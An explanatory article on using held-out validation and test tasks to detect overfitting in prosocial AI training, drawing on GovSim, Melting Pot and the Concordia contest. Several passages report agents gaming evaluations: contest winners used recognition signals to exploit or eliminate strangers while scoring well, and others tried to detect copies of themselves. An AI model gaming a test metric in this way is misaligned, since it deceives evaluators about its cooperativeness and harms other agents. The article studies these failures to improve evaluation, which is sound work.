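# Held-out validation and test tasks for detecting overfitting in prosocial training

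## What held-out tasks are, and what overfitting means for prosocial training

Held-out tasks are problems that developers keep out of an AI system's training to test later whether the system learned something general or only the problems it practised on. A system that does well on its practice problems and badly on new ones of the same kind has overfitted. The idea comes from statistics and is routine in machine learning. Prosocial training is meant to make AI systems cooperate, share, keep promises or refrain from harming others. Overfitting is a particular worry in prosocial training because developers want the system to learn a general way of treating others but can train it on only a small sample of the situations that call for it.

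In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes a language model (continues training a finished model on a narrower set of examples) to share a common resource. The training task is a fishing game in which five players take fish from a lake each month. The remaining fish then double, but the fish die out if the players take too much. After training, the model takes a modest catch in nearly every game. The developer then tests the same model on a game in which five players draw on a shared computing budget that refills by the same rule, and the model takes everything in the first round. The model had learned something about fish, or about the phrasing of the fishing prompt, and no score on the fishing game could have revealed this.

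Real models can be this sensitive to the story around a dilemma. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim with three versions of one resource problem: a fishery, a pasture and a polluting industry. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery and added a mathematically equivalent task in which housemates must clear accumulating trash. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, emptied the lake in the first month but kept the house habitable for all twelve months. Of the eleven models that played both tasks, three lasted the full year in every fishing run and eight in every trash run. Nobody had fine-tuned these models on either task, so the difference is not a case of overfitting. Each model played only three to five runs, but the results suggest that a good score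 on one version of a dilemma may not carry over to another.

### Prosocial behaviour as something measured

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others or the group, often at some cost to the actor. Researchers measure it indirectly, for example by how much money a model gives away, how many months a shared resource lasts, or how the model scores on a questionnaire, and these measures can disagree about the same model. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents that described the users of AI chatbots either as helpful people or as exploiters. The copies trained on documents about exploiters scored lower than the other trained copies on a standard trust questionnaire. But they sent more money than the original model did in a trust game, where the player sends money to a stranger who may or may not return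 some of it. In a shared-resource simulation, placing one of these copies among four ordinary agents was enough to make all 15 groups collapse before the twelve months ended. Whether the training made the model less prosocial depends on which measure is used, so each study's result has to be reported with its measure.

A second ambiguity is whether a score measures capabilities (what a system can do) or propensities (what it tends to do), a distinction drawn in the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*. The two are easy to confuse in the fishing game. A model that is inclined to share but doesn't understand the doubling rule will overfish by accident, while a selfish model that understands the rule may keep the lake alive as long as doing so benefits it. Scoring by months of survival would rank the selfish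 model higher. Cooperative skill can also be used to cause harm. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which lists understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as the key cooperative capabilities, warns that cooperative competence can help a group exclude outsiders and is close to the ability to coerce.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether models cooperate out of good judgement or by default. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses a target of 120, or 20 units per player, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. Below *p* = ½, the group does best on average if nobody pays; above it, the group does best if it pays exactly the target. The researchers ran five commercial models, each playing with copies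 of itself, at eleven values of *p*. Four of the five still contributed at *p* = 0, when there was no catastrophe to prevent. A group that pays the equal split at zero risk loses half its money and helps nobody, so neither self-interest nor concern for the group can explain the payment. When asked separately which strategy paid better, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, so they had at least part of the skill, but they still contributed the same amount. Their contributions came from what Huynh and colleagues call a default, which a test at high risk alone could not have distinguished from good judgement.

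### Training, validation and test tasks

Developers who want to measure generalisation divide their tasks into three sets. Training tasks are those whose scores or examples are used to change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or, if the agent is code wrapped around a model, to change that code. Developers don't train on validation tasks, but use them to choose between methods, settings, or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They use test tasks for neither purpose, and score them only once, after the choice is final. Validation and test tasks are both held out, so the phrase "held-out score" is ambiguous unless the writer says which set was used.

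Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score tends to make that score too high, even if the model never trains on the validation tasks. Suppose that ten checkpoints each have a true score of 60, and that their measured scores vary independently around 60 with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best measured score will be about 66 on average. A developer who picks that checkpoint and reports 66 is reporting six points of luck, and the checkpoint will score about 60 on fresh tasks. The validation set is still useful for finding better checkpoints when their quality differs, but the winning score is no longer an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's quality. Hill-climbing makes this worse. A developer who repeatedly changes a method and keeps whatever raises the validation score gradually fits the method to the peculiarities of the validation tasks, even though none of them enter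 the training data. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the validation set and how often developers consult it.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the gain on training tasks minus the gain on held-out tasks, both measured against the model as it was before the prosocial training:

$$
\text{gap} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}})
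$$

Here *T* is the average score on the training tasks and *H* the average score on one held-out set.

Suppose training raises a model's score by 40 points on the training tasks, 22 on the validation tasks and 9 on the test tasks. The 18-point gap between training and validation suggests that nearly half of the improvement is specific to the training tasks. The further 13-point drop from validation to test suggests that the developers overfitted to the validation set when they used it to make choices. The 9-point gain on the test tasks is the best available estimate of how much of the improvement carries over to similar new tasks.

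Each of these results has other possible explanations. The test tasks may be harder. Subtracting the earlier score corrects for a lower starting point, but not for some tasks being harder to improve on. A ceiling on scores can also create a gap in gains. If the training tasks went from 50 to 90 out of 100 and the validation tasks from 72 to 94, the gains are 40 and 22, as before. But training closed 80 per cent of the headroom (the distance from the starting score to a perfect one) on the first set and 79 per cent on the second, so the validation gap almost disappears. If the test tasks went from 50 to 59, training closed only 18 per cent of their headroom, and the ceiling does not explain that shortfall. A gap could also be due to chance when the sets are small, or to a change of scorer between them.

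Randomly dividing a single pool of tasks into validation and test sets rules out several other explanations for a drop in scores. The two sets then differ in difficulty only by chance, so a systematic drop from validation to test points to selection on the validation results. The drawback is that the test tasks closely resemble the validation tasks, so a good test result supports a narrower conclusion.

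### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

In-distribution tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, and out-of-distribution tasks come from a different one. Calling a task out-of-distribution is only informative if we specify the difference, which may be in the wording, the domain, the partners or the format. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. Known forks seen from held-out angles are in-distribution, and a new fork of similar design is barely out-of-distribution. If the network trains on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four falls between the training examples, while a fork with six falls outside their range in one respect only. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below against the light, is far outside in several respects at once. The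 same distinctions apply to the fishing game. A model trained in groups of four and six players generalises more easily to groups of five than to groups of fifty, and more easily to either than to a task about a computing budget.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, separated the effects of new environments from those of new partners. Two agents on a grid earned a reward only if both reached the same goal and stayed there. The researchers held out some goal locations and some partners, then tested each method on every combination of familiar or new locations and partners. All the methods did well when both were familiar. Agents trained in one fixed environment failed at new locations, even if they had practised with varied partners. An agent trained with copies of itself across many environments coped with new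 locations but did worse with a new partner, a weakness that a test with only new locations would not have revealed. When both were new, it earned about half as much as the method Zhang and colleagues propose, which varies both in training. The players' interests coincided completely, so the task measures skill rather than disposition, but tests of prosocial training also need to specify what is new. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, deliberately chose to test agents with unfamiliar players, typically alongside familiar ones, in games whose rules and surroundings the agents already know.

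### What training and development can overfit

Training that was supposed to produce a general improvement can overfit to at least seven things. The table describes how overfitting to each might look in the fishing game.

| What the gain depends on | How it would look | Held-out change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Particular items | Restraint only at the fish stocks that appeared in training | New starting stocks, same text |
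| Wording | Restraint that hangs on "lake" or "cooperate" | Paraphrases and neutral labels |
| Payoffs | The same catch at every growth rate | New growth rates and penalties |
| Partners | Success beside copies of itself, ruin beside a greedy player | Players from another source |
| Task format | Restraint in multiple-choice answers, none in a long negotiation | The same dilemma in another format |
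| The judge | Warmer talk of fairness with an unchanged catch | A different judge, or a count of the fish |
| The developers' own choices | A method that happens to suit the validation tasks | A test set that stays closed until the choice is final |

A model's behaviour in a test of cooperation can depend on the prompt's wording. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenters changed the prompt step by step: they removed a hint about the game's equilibrium, made the framing neutral, rescaled the payoffs, and finally replaced the action labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". Removing the hint did not affect behaviour, but changing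 the labels did. A developer who trained and tested with the usual labels could therefore mistake a response to the labels for a response to the dilemma.

The last two rows of the table, on judge models and developers' choices, differ from the rest. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's behaviour. If training has taught a model to produce what a particular judge scores highly, new tasks graded by the same judge will show a gain on every set and no gap between training and held-out scores. With developers' choices, the problem is the decision about which weights to keep, and the weights themselves may not be overfitted.

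### Why social behaviour is a hard case

The right action in a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, depends on what the other players do, whereas a held-out arithmetic problem has one fixed answer. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small model, trained by a method called Advantage Alignment, that cooperated with a partner who always cooperated and defected against one who always defected. A test that counts cooperative moves would penalise the model for defecting against the defector. *SODE* (2026), an evaluation built on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reports that models tuned to follow instructions can stay too cooperative and become easy to exploit. A model that always cooperates would show no generalisation gap on any set of tasks that rewards cooperating, however different those tasks were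 from its training, even though it had generalised the wrong rule. Detecting this requires counter-tasks, in which the action that looks cooperative or cautious is the wrong one.

Social tasks are also few and costly to build. For *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) paid crowdworkers between $2.50 and $3.50 for each scenario with a given game structure, then checked and edited every scenario by hand because so many contained errors. They also had a language model write 400 prisoner's dilemmas, of which crowdworkers accepted 34 per cent. Checking was also difficult. In the worst case, the prisoner's dilemma, judges passed 85 per cent of the scenarios that lacked the intended structure. The project produced 786 usable scenarios across all the games. The language model belonged to the GPT-3 family, so its acceptance rate is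 a poor guide to what current models could produce, but someone must still verify that each scenario has the intended incentives.

Often there is also no agreed correct answer. Chan and colleagues mostly don't say which action a model should take, and note that defection is rational in a single prisoner's dilemma but not necessarily in one that repeats indefinitely. Even people who agree on a task's structure can disagree about whose welfare counts. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025), models set prices as two competing sellers. Under prompts that subtly encouraged collusion, the ordinary GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, and a version fine-tuned on a moral utility function charged the least. Sellers who keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, so a developer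 who scores the task has to decide beforehand which of the two groups "prosocial" refers to.

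## Melting Pot: testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot is a suite of multiplayer computer games for testing whether artificial agents trained together can also deal with unfamiliar ones. Researchers at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, released it in 2021 and expanded it in 2022. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) addresses the amount of human work needed to create held-out tests for game-playing agents. A held-out test of image recognition needs only more labelled pictures, but testing a game-playing agent usually requires someone to design and program a new game. In a game with several players, however, each player is part of the environment that the others face, so replacing some players gives the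 rest a new task on the same map with the same rules. One game can therefore supply many held-out tests, and reinforcement learning can automate much of the work of producing the new players.

The substrate is the game, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is the set of players the designers supply, and the focal agents are the agents under test. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players each. The 2022 version, which Agapiou and colleagues describe, has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and lets players in one game have different roles.

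### The protocol

Developers first train a group of agents on the substrate, which they can access without limit. They may use any training method, as long as they don't train on the test scenarios. In the 2021 experiments, seven agents trained together for a billion steps in a seven-player game, and each played only with the other six. Agents trained this way can become very good at dealing with one another's habits, and the test is designed to detect this kind of overfitting.

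Meanwhile the designers build the background population by deciding how a player should behave and writing a reward that produces the behaviour, such as a point for each piece of pollution removed. This is easier than the focal agents' task, because the designers can reward game events that the players can't see directly. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and connect them with a short script, such as "clean only while somebody else is cleaning". They watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that don't behave as intended.

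At test time the focal agents stop learning. The test program fills some places in the game with random draws from the trained group and the rest with background players. The draws are independent, so a group that relies on one particular member to do all the cleaning may find itself with two copies of that member or none. The score is the average reward of the *m* focal players:

$$
\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]
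$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward that player *i* collects in an episode. The background players' rewards do not count toward the score. Agapiou and colleagues say they wanted one measure for the whole suite, which includes purely competitive games. In those games, all players' rewards always sum to zero, so a measure of total welfare would give every agent the same score.

Resident mode tests whether the focal agents, who are the majority, can maintain their conventions when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to adapt to the conventions of others. Some scenarios divide the places equally. Leibo and colleagues also included a "universalization" test, in which copies of a single agent fill every place. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent, but it does not test generalisation to new partners because there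 are no unfamiliar players.

### One game, several kinds of stranger

Clean Up is a game for seven players who earn one point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. A player can clean the river, but must leave the orchard to do so. Everyone is better off if somebody cleans, but each player would rather someone else did it. The table lists five of the scenarios that Leibo and colleagues built on this game.

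| Background players | Focal and background players | What earns the focal agents most |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists who clean and rarely eat | 3 and 4 | Eating, and leaving the river to the altruists |
| Free riders who never clean | 4 and 3 | Keeping the river clean among themselves |
| Turn-takers who clean first | 3 and 4 | Eating first, then alternating |
| Turn-takers who eat first | 3 and 4 | Cleaning first, then alternating |
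| One player who cleans only if at least two others do | 6 and 1 | Keeping two agents at the river at all times |

In the scenario where the turn-takers eat first, the four background players switch between eating and cleaning every 250 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The three focal agents do best if they clean for the first 250 steps and then switch tasks whenever the background players do. An agent that had learned a general way of sharing work would do roughly this.

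Suppose the focal agents had trained only with one another and had learned to clean until someone else failed to clean, then never clean again. This rule works well in training, where everyone starts by cleaning. In the test, the agents meet four players who go straight to the apples, so they stop cleaning for good, and nobody cleans the river in the first and third quarters of the episode. The training score could not have revealed this problem, because no one in training ever ate first.

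An agent that cleans for all 1,000 steps would also score badly, since it would hardly eat. It is the most generous of the three and would benefit the strangers, but its low focal score does not distinguish it from the agent that gave up. The scenario with altruists also penalizes an agent that keeps cleaning when others are already doing the work.

Eating while four altruists clean does them little harm, since the river rarely needs more than two cleaners at once. Other scenarios reward antisocial behaviour. In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each, a defector earns 4 against a cooperator who earns nothing, and two defectors earn 1 each. One scenario places a single focal agent among seven players who always cooperate. The visitor can defect to raise its own reward per encounter from 3 to 4, but this lowers its partner's from 3 to 0, so the pair's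 total falls from 6 to 4. The losing partner also sits out the next 200 steps. Only the visitor's reward counts toward the score, and Leibo and colleagues state that a rational visitor's objective here is to exploit the cooperators. When six focal agents host two such cooperators, the best-scoring policy is to defect against the guests and cooperate with one another.

### What the 2021 tests found

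Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. For each algorithm, they trained a selfish version, which received its own reward, and a prosocial version, which received the average reward of the whole group. "Prosocial" here describes the training reward, and the experiment tests whether training for the group's benefit produces behaviour that carries over to unfamiliar partners. The purely competitive games, where the average reward is always zero, had no prosocial versions.

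The researchers put scores on a common scale by setting the worst agent in each scenario to 0 and the best to 1. The comparison included an agent that acted at random and "exploiters", which trained directly on a test scenario for up to a billion steps to estimate the highest possible score. The exploiters did not provide a good estimate in Clean Up or in a game about overharvesting apples, because they pursued their own reward in situations that required cooperation, so even training on the test does not guarantee a good score when the training reward is wrong.

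Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones in the test scenarios. Overfitting was clearest in two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, where the prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE matched the selfish versions in training but fell closer to the random agent's score with unfamiliar partners. In Stag Hunt, two players who both choose stag earn 4 each, a player who chooses stag alone earns nothing, and choosing hare earns 2 regardless of the partner. An agent trained with stag hunters and then placed with seven hare hunters earns nothing if it keeps choosing stag, whereas choosing hare would earn it 2.

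Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents learned only cooperative strategies in training, so defectors could exploit them. The claim about training is convincing, but "exploit" seems too strong for Stag Hunt, because the hare hunter earns the same 2 points whether or not its partner tries for the stag. In Bach or Stravinsky, the unfamiliar partners insist on one of two conventions, and both sides earn nothing if they fail to match. In both games, the agents failed to adjust to what their partners were doing, which is a broader problem than being too trusting.

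Some low scores had causes other than overfitting. When all players share one reward, an agent has trouble working out which of its actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing while others work. In the two cooking games, neither prosocial nor selfish agents did better than random even in training, so there was no learned behaviour to test. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random, presumably because the selfish agents never discovered that cleaning was worthwhile.

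The ranking also depended on whose reward the researchers measured. In a secondary analysis, they measured the background players' reward in games that were not purely competitive, excluding resident-mode scenarios because those contain too few background players. On average, the background players earned more when they played with prosocial agents, even though those agents did worse on Melting Pot's main score. The two measures would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether prosocial training had worked.

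If narrow experience causes the overfitting, more varied training should help. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Quantifying the Effects of Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the levels (the layouts on which agents train) by generating them automatically, and separately varied the partners. Training on many levels significantly improved performance on held-out levels, though it sometimes lowered performance on the training levels. Varied partners helped in some games but not in others. Using larger groups and using agents with differing internal motivations were both effective ways to vary the partners. A developer who trains on many levels should expect the generalisation gap to shrink partly because the training score falls, and should check that the held-out score itself has risen.

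### The 2023 contest

Anyone can download Melting Pot's scenarios, so developers can use them as validation tasks. The organisers of a public contest in 2023 therefore built new scenarios. The contest attracted more than 600 participants (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). Each team had to submit agents for four games: Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, a game of planting berries, and Territory: Rooms. In the last, nine players earn reward from walls they have claimed and can eliminate one another.

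| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could do | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones, with code | Submit twice a day and see scores | 4 | 8 of 73 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 hidden ones | See scores and revise for ten days | 20 | 8 of 23 |
| Final evaluation | 51 hidden ones | Choose up to three earlier submissions | 80 | 8 of 23 |

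The baseline was the best result from Melting Pot 2.0. The same number of teams beat it in all three phases, but this count can hide a large drop in scores from public to hidden scenarios, since a team that fell from far above the baseline to just above it would still be included. Trivedi and colleagues do not report how much each team's score changed between phases, so the contest gives no estimate of the generalisation gap.

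The final set also included the 12 practice scenarios, which were a random sample of its 51, three from each game. Teams had therefore already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the test, and only the other 39 scenarios were test tasks in the strict sense. Each team was ranked by whichever of its chosen submissions scored highest in the final. This is another small selection on test results, though 80 episodes per scenario leave little room for luck. The organisers concluded that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had anticipated. They had built both sets from the same kinds of scenario, varying features such as the number of focal agents and the strategies of the strangers.

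The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each game, which the developers improved by watching how the programs performed and changing the rules. This is hill-climbing done by people, and it shows that overfitting does not require a trained model. Other top entries used reinforcement learning with specially designed rewards, or methods that pool the rewards of all agents, and one more team near the top wrote rules by hand. One team added the public background players to its training but found that they slowed it down without helping much.

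In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents began by turning around and firing their claiming beams in a fixed sequence. They spared neighbours that did the same and tried to eliminate the rest, which had to be background players. In Clean Up, they lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two closest to the water became cleaners while the others went to eat. In the prisoner's dilemma, they collected the "defect" resource whenever they could see it.

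Programs that rely on signals of this kind pass a test with unfamiliar partners for the wrong reason. The Territory program only has to detect that its partners are strangers, so it will work with almost any new background population that doesn't copy the signal. Adding more hidden scenarios of the same type would probably not have exposed it. The contest's organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked entries by the focal agents' reward. An agent could do well in the scenarios they chose while promoting social welfare, but it didn't have to.

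The organisers noticed the problem when they looked at the background players' rewards and at recordings of the games. High-scoring teams often left the background players badly off, particularly teams that had written their policies by hand. In one recording, two focal agents kill the only background player near them and then divide the territory peacefully. The two highest-ranked teams also owed their positions to a few games and did very badly in others, which averaging over all scenarios had hidden.

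### Ability profiles and what the scores measured

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the contest results to estimate the abilities of 26 entries. They used Measurement Layouts, a statistical model that estimates a system's abilities from its scores and what each task requires. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios using a list of 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or following the group's convention. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept the seven demands that tended to go with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

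For each entry the model estimates seven abilities, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_7$, and a "base chance" $\rho$, all between 0 and 1. It then predicts the entry's score in a scenario as a product of seven factors:

$$
\text{predicted score} = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad
\lambda_j =
\begin{cases}
\theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j\\
\rho & \text{if it does not}
\end{cases}
$$

Because the factors multiply, an entry can't make up for a missing ability by being good at something else. The winning team's best entry had an estimated base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity of 0.42. For an entry from Team 4, which finished lower, the corresponding estimates were 0.81 and 0.83. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts scores of about 0.29 for the winner and 0.22 for Team 4. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the winner's predicted score falls to 0.14 while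 Team 4's stays at about 0.23.

Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, so they did better in scenarios without prosocial demands, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. The researchers conclude that leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. This seems to have been true of both the entries that learned and the hand-written winner.

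The base chances are weaker evidence than they look. Most scenarios involve few of the seven demands, so $\rho$ supplies most of the factors in the product, and any entry with a high average score is likely to receive a high $\rho$. It is more informative that the abilities did not rise with the scores, but some demands occur in only a handful of scenarios, and the model does not account for which game a scenario belongs to. The winner was especially weak in the prisoner's dilemma, so its low reciprocity may partly reflect one badly chosen program for that game. Tešić and colleagues also interpreted only profiles for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. This condition would tend to exclude an entry that coped equally well with and without the demands, because the demands would not predict its scores, even though that entry might be the most prosocial.

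Even with these reservations, the analysis agrees with what the organisers saw in the recordings and with the scenarios' payoffs. Keeping the strangers hidden protects a test against agents that have merely adapted to familiar partners. But the focal agents' reward still doesn't measure how they treat others, and a policy of exploiting strangers can generalise very well. The simplest correction for a developer evaluating prosocial training is to report the background players' reward next to the focal agents' on the same held-out scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma with seven cooperators, this would show both the visitor's extra point and the three points its partner lost. Trivedi and colleagues recommended using several measures of welfare, ranking teams game by game, and making the hidden scenarios more varied. They intended to apply these lessons in a successor contest for language-model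 agents, built on the Concordia simulation framework.

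## The Concordia contest: testing language agents in unseen social scenarios

The Concordia contest was a 2024 competition to build language-model agents that could cooperate with strangers in unfamiliar social situations. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and several universities ran it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as the successor to the Melting Pot contest. It attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (December 2025).

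No team trained a model for the contest's evaluation. Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it, known as scaffolding. The code decides what the model reads before it acts. It can store memories, do arithmetic, or put several questions to the model in turn. If *o* is what an agent observes and *f* is a team's code, the agent's policy is

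$$
\pi(o) = \text{LLM}(f(o))
$$

and only *f* differs between entries. The organisers also limited how many times an agent could call the model at each step, so that a team couldn't win by spending more on computing.

Since the weights never change, any overfitting comes from teams repeatedly adjusting their code to raise the score. After a failed negotiation, a team might add a line to the prompt and keep it because the score goes up, although the line helps only in that negotiation. The practice scenarios were therefore training tasks, even though no model was trained on them.

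### Five games

Concordia, the software behind the contest, works like a tabletop role-playing game. A language model acts as game master and describes the situation to each player. The players reply in ordinary language, the game master decides what happens, and another model-based component scores the outcome. Each character has its own memories, personality and social position. A team doesn't know in advance which character its agent will play, so its code has to work for all of them.

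The organisers built every scenario on one of five games, or substrates.

| Game | The dilemma | Abilities the organisers expected it to require |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub Coordination | Friends prefer different pubs but want to meet, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
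| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day between striking for better pay and earning a wage | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must satisfy their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |

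The organisers chose the labels in the last column while designing the games, before they had seen any entry, so the scores can contradict predictions based on the labels. A researcher who labels tasks after seeing the results can always find a label that the failures share.

### What was new at the test

According to Smith and colleagues, the development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024. During it, a team could submit an agent once a day and receive an automated score on the public scenarios. AIML-K's *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, a notice from the winner's laboratory, reports 878 submissions in this phase, an average of at most 35 for each of the 25 teams that finished. Of the 20 teams that answered a later survey, 14 said that a lack of computing power had held them back, and 16 mentioned using the submission site for debugging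 and analysis.

Teams also learned from one another's scores by watching which agents led the public leaderboard, guessing their methods from their names, and adjusting their own entries. A few teams disguised their agents' names to prevent this. A team could therefore fit its code to the public scenarios partly through other teams' experiments, so its number of submissions understates how much feedback it received.

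The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios. Unlike the Melting Pot contest, this one had no hidden practice round, so the scenarios were proper test tasks. However, teams had no separate validation set that might have revealed overfitting.

CBMM, a research centre at MIT, told entrants in its announcement *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024) that the test would involve social situations absent from the development phase. The new scenarios differed from the public ones in place, time and number of players, and the designers had kept the partners hidden, but the five sets of rules were the same. An agent might face a strike in another town, with more workers and less reliable colleagues, but not a new kind of dilemma. The contest also tested every entry on one model, Gemma 2, so it can't show whether code that suits Gemma 2 would work with another model.

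This means an agent could rely on a separate strategy for each game. One of the better entries, super_agent, followed a risk-averse strategy that its description calls "adapted per scenario". The adaptation might carry over to other dilemmas if it came from reasoning about each new situation, but not if it came from recognising which of the five games was under way. Testing on the 14 scenarios could not have shown which it was.

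### Making cooperation pay

In Melting Pot, an agent could raise its score by exploiting generous partners. Smith and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the scenarios cooperation-eliciting, meaning an agent can achieve its own goal only by finding and securing gains it shares with others. They sorted the strategies in each game into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. They then wrote partners based on common human behaviour, such as naive altruists, stubborn players, and people who cooperate if others do, and chose combinations in which cooperating should benefit the agent.

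A simplified version of the labour game, with hypothetical numbers, shows how this might work. Five workers, one of them the agent under test, have four working days left after a wage cut. On the first day, each worker either works for 4 coins or strikes and earns nothing. Everyone works the remaining three days, and the boss pays 8 coins a day if at least four workers went on strike, or 4 coins a day if fewer did. The agent's total earnings depend on how many others strike.

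| Other workers on strike | Agent strikes | Agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 |

Striking raises the agent's earnings only when exactly three others strike. If only two others have agreed to strike, the agent does best to persuade a third and then join them, which gives it 24 coins instead of 16. The game therefore rewards persuading others as well as being willing to strike.

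In the bottom row, an agent whose four colleagues are all on strike earns most by working. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their games contain such short-term temptations, but say that giving in to them typically lowered an agent's own returns as well as the group's. In the real game, workers can strike on several days, so colleagues who notice a strikebreaker can refuse to join the next strike.

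Suppose a team has practised on the five-worker version and written the instruction "strike if three others have agreed". The instruction still works if the organisers move the strike from a coal mine in 1910 to a shipyard in 1950. It fails if they also raise the number of workers to seven and the number of strikers needed to six, because the agent will walk out with only three colleagues and lose a day's pay in a failed strike. Changing the number of players can therefore expose an error that changing the setting would miss. But the instruction "in a wage dispute, find out how many strikers are needed" would pass both tests, although it is useless in the other four games.

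Some held-out scenarios included partners who offered no opportunity to cooperate. For example, if two of the five workers refuse ever to strike, the other three can't reach the threshold, and the agent should go to work. These scenarios were counter-tasks, since an agent that cooperates regardless of its partners would lose. They were consistent with the organisers' instructions to entrants, which were to look for cooperative strategies while avoiding irrational losses.

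Making cooperation profitable removes much of the reward for exploitation that distorted the Melting Pot scores, but it also makes agents' motives for cooperating harder to identify. An agent that joins the strike out of concern for its colleagues earns the same 24 coins as one that joins for the money. The contest therefore measured the ability to cooperate when cooperation is profitable, and an agent might behave quite differently when it isn't. Smith and colleagues' protocol bases the score on the share of players who act cooperatively together, but the contest ranked agents by their own returns, as the Cooperative AI Foundation had announced in its call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*.

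There is some evidence that cooperation increased agents' returns. A language model read the agents' transcripts and rated them from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy and consistency. These ratings correlated with returns. The correlation could partly reflect competence, because an agent that loses track of the conversation will probably seem inconsistent and unfair, and will also earn low returns.

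Not every entrant tried to build a cooperative agent. One team described the contest as a zero-sum environment and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating their statements with changes. Two other agents tried to detect when they were playing with copies of themselves, a trick that had helped to win the Melting Pot contest. These two agents ranked 20th and 23rd out of 26. Either may have failed for unrelated reasons, but recognising copies was not enough to win this contest.

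### Results

Smith and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. In several scenarios the average was above 0.5, and in one it approached 0.9.

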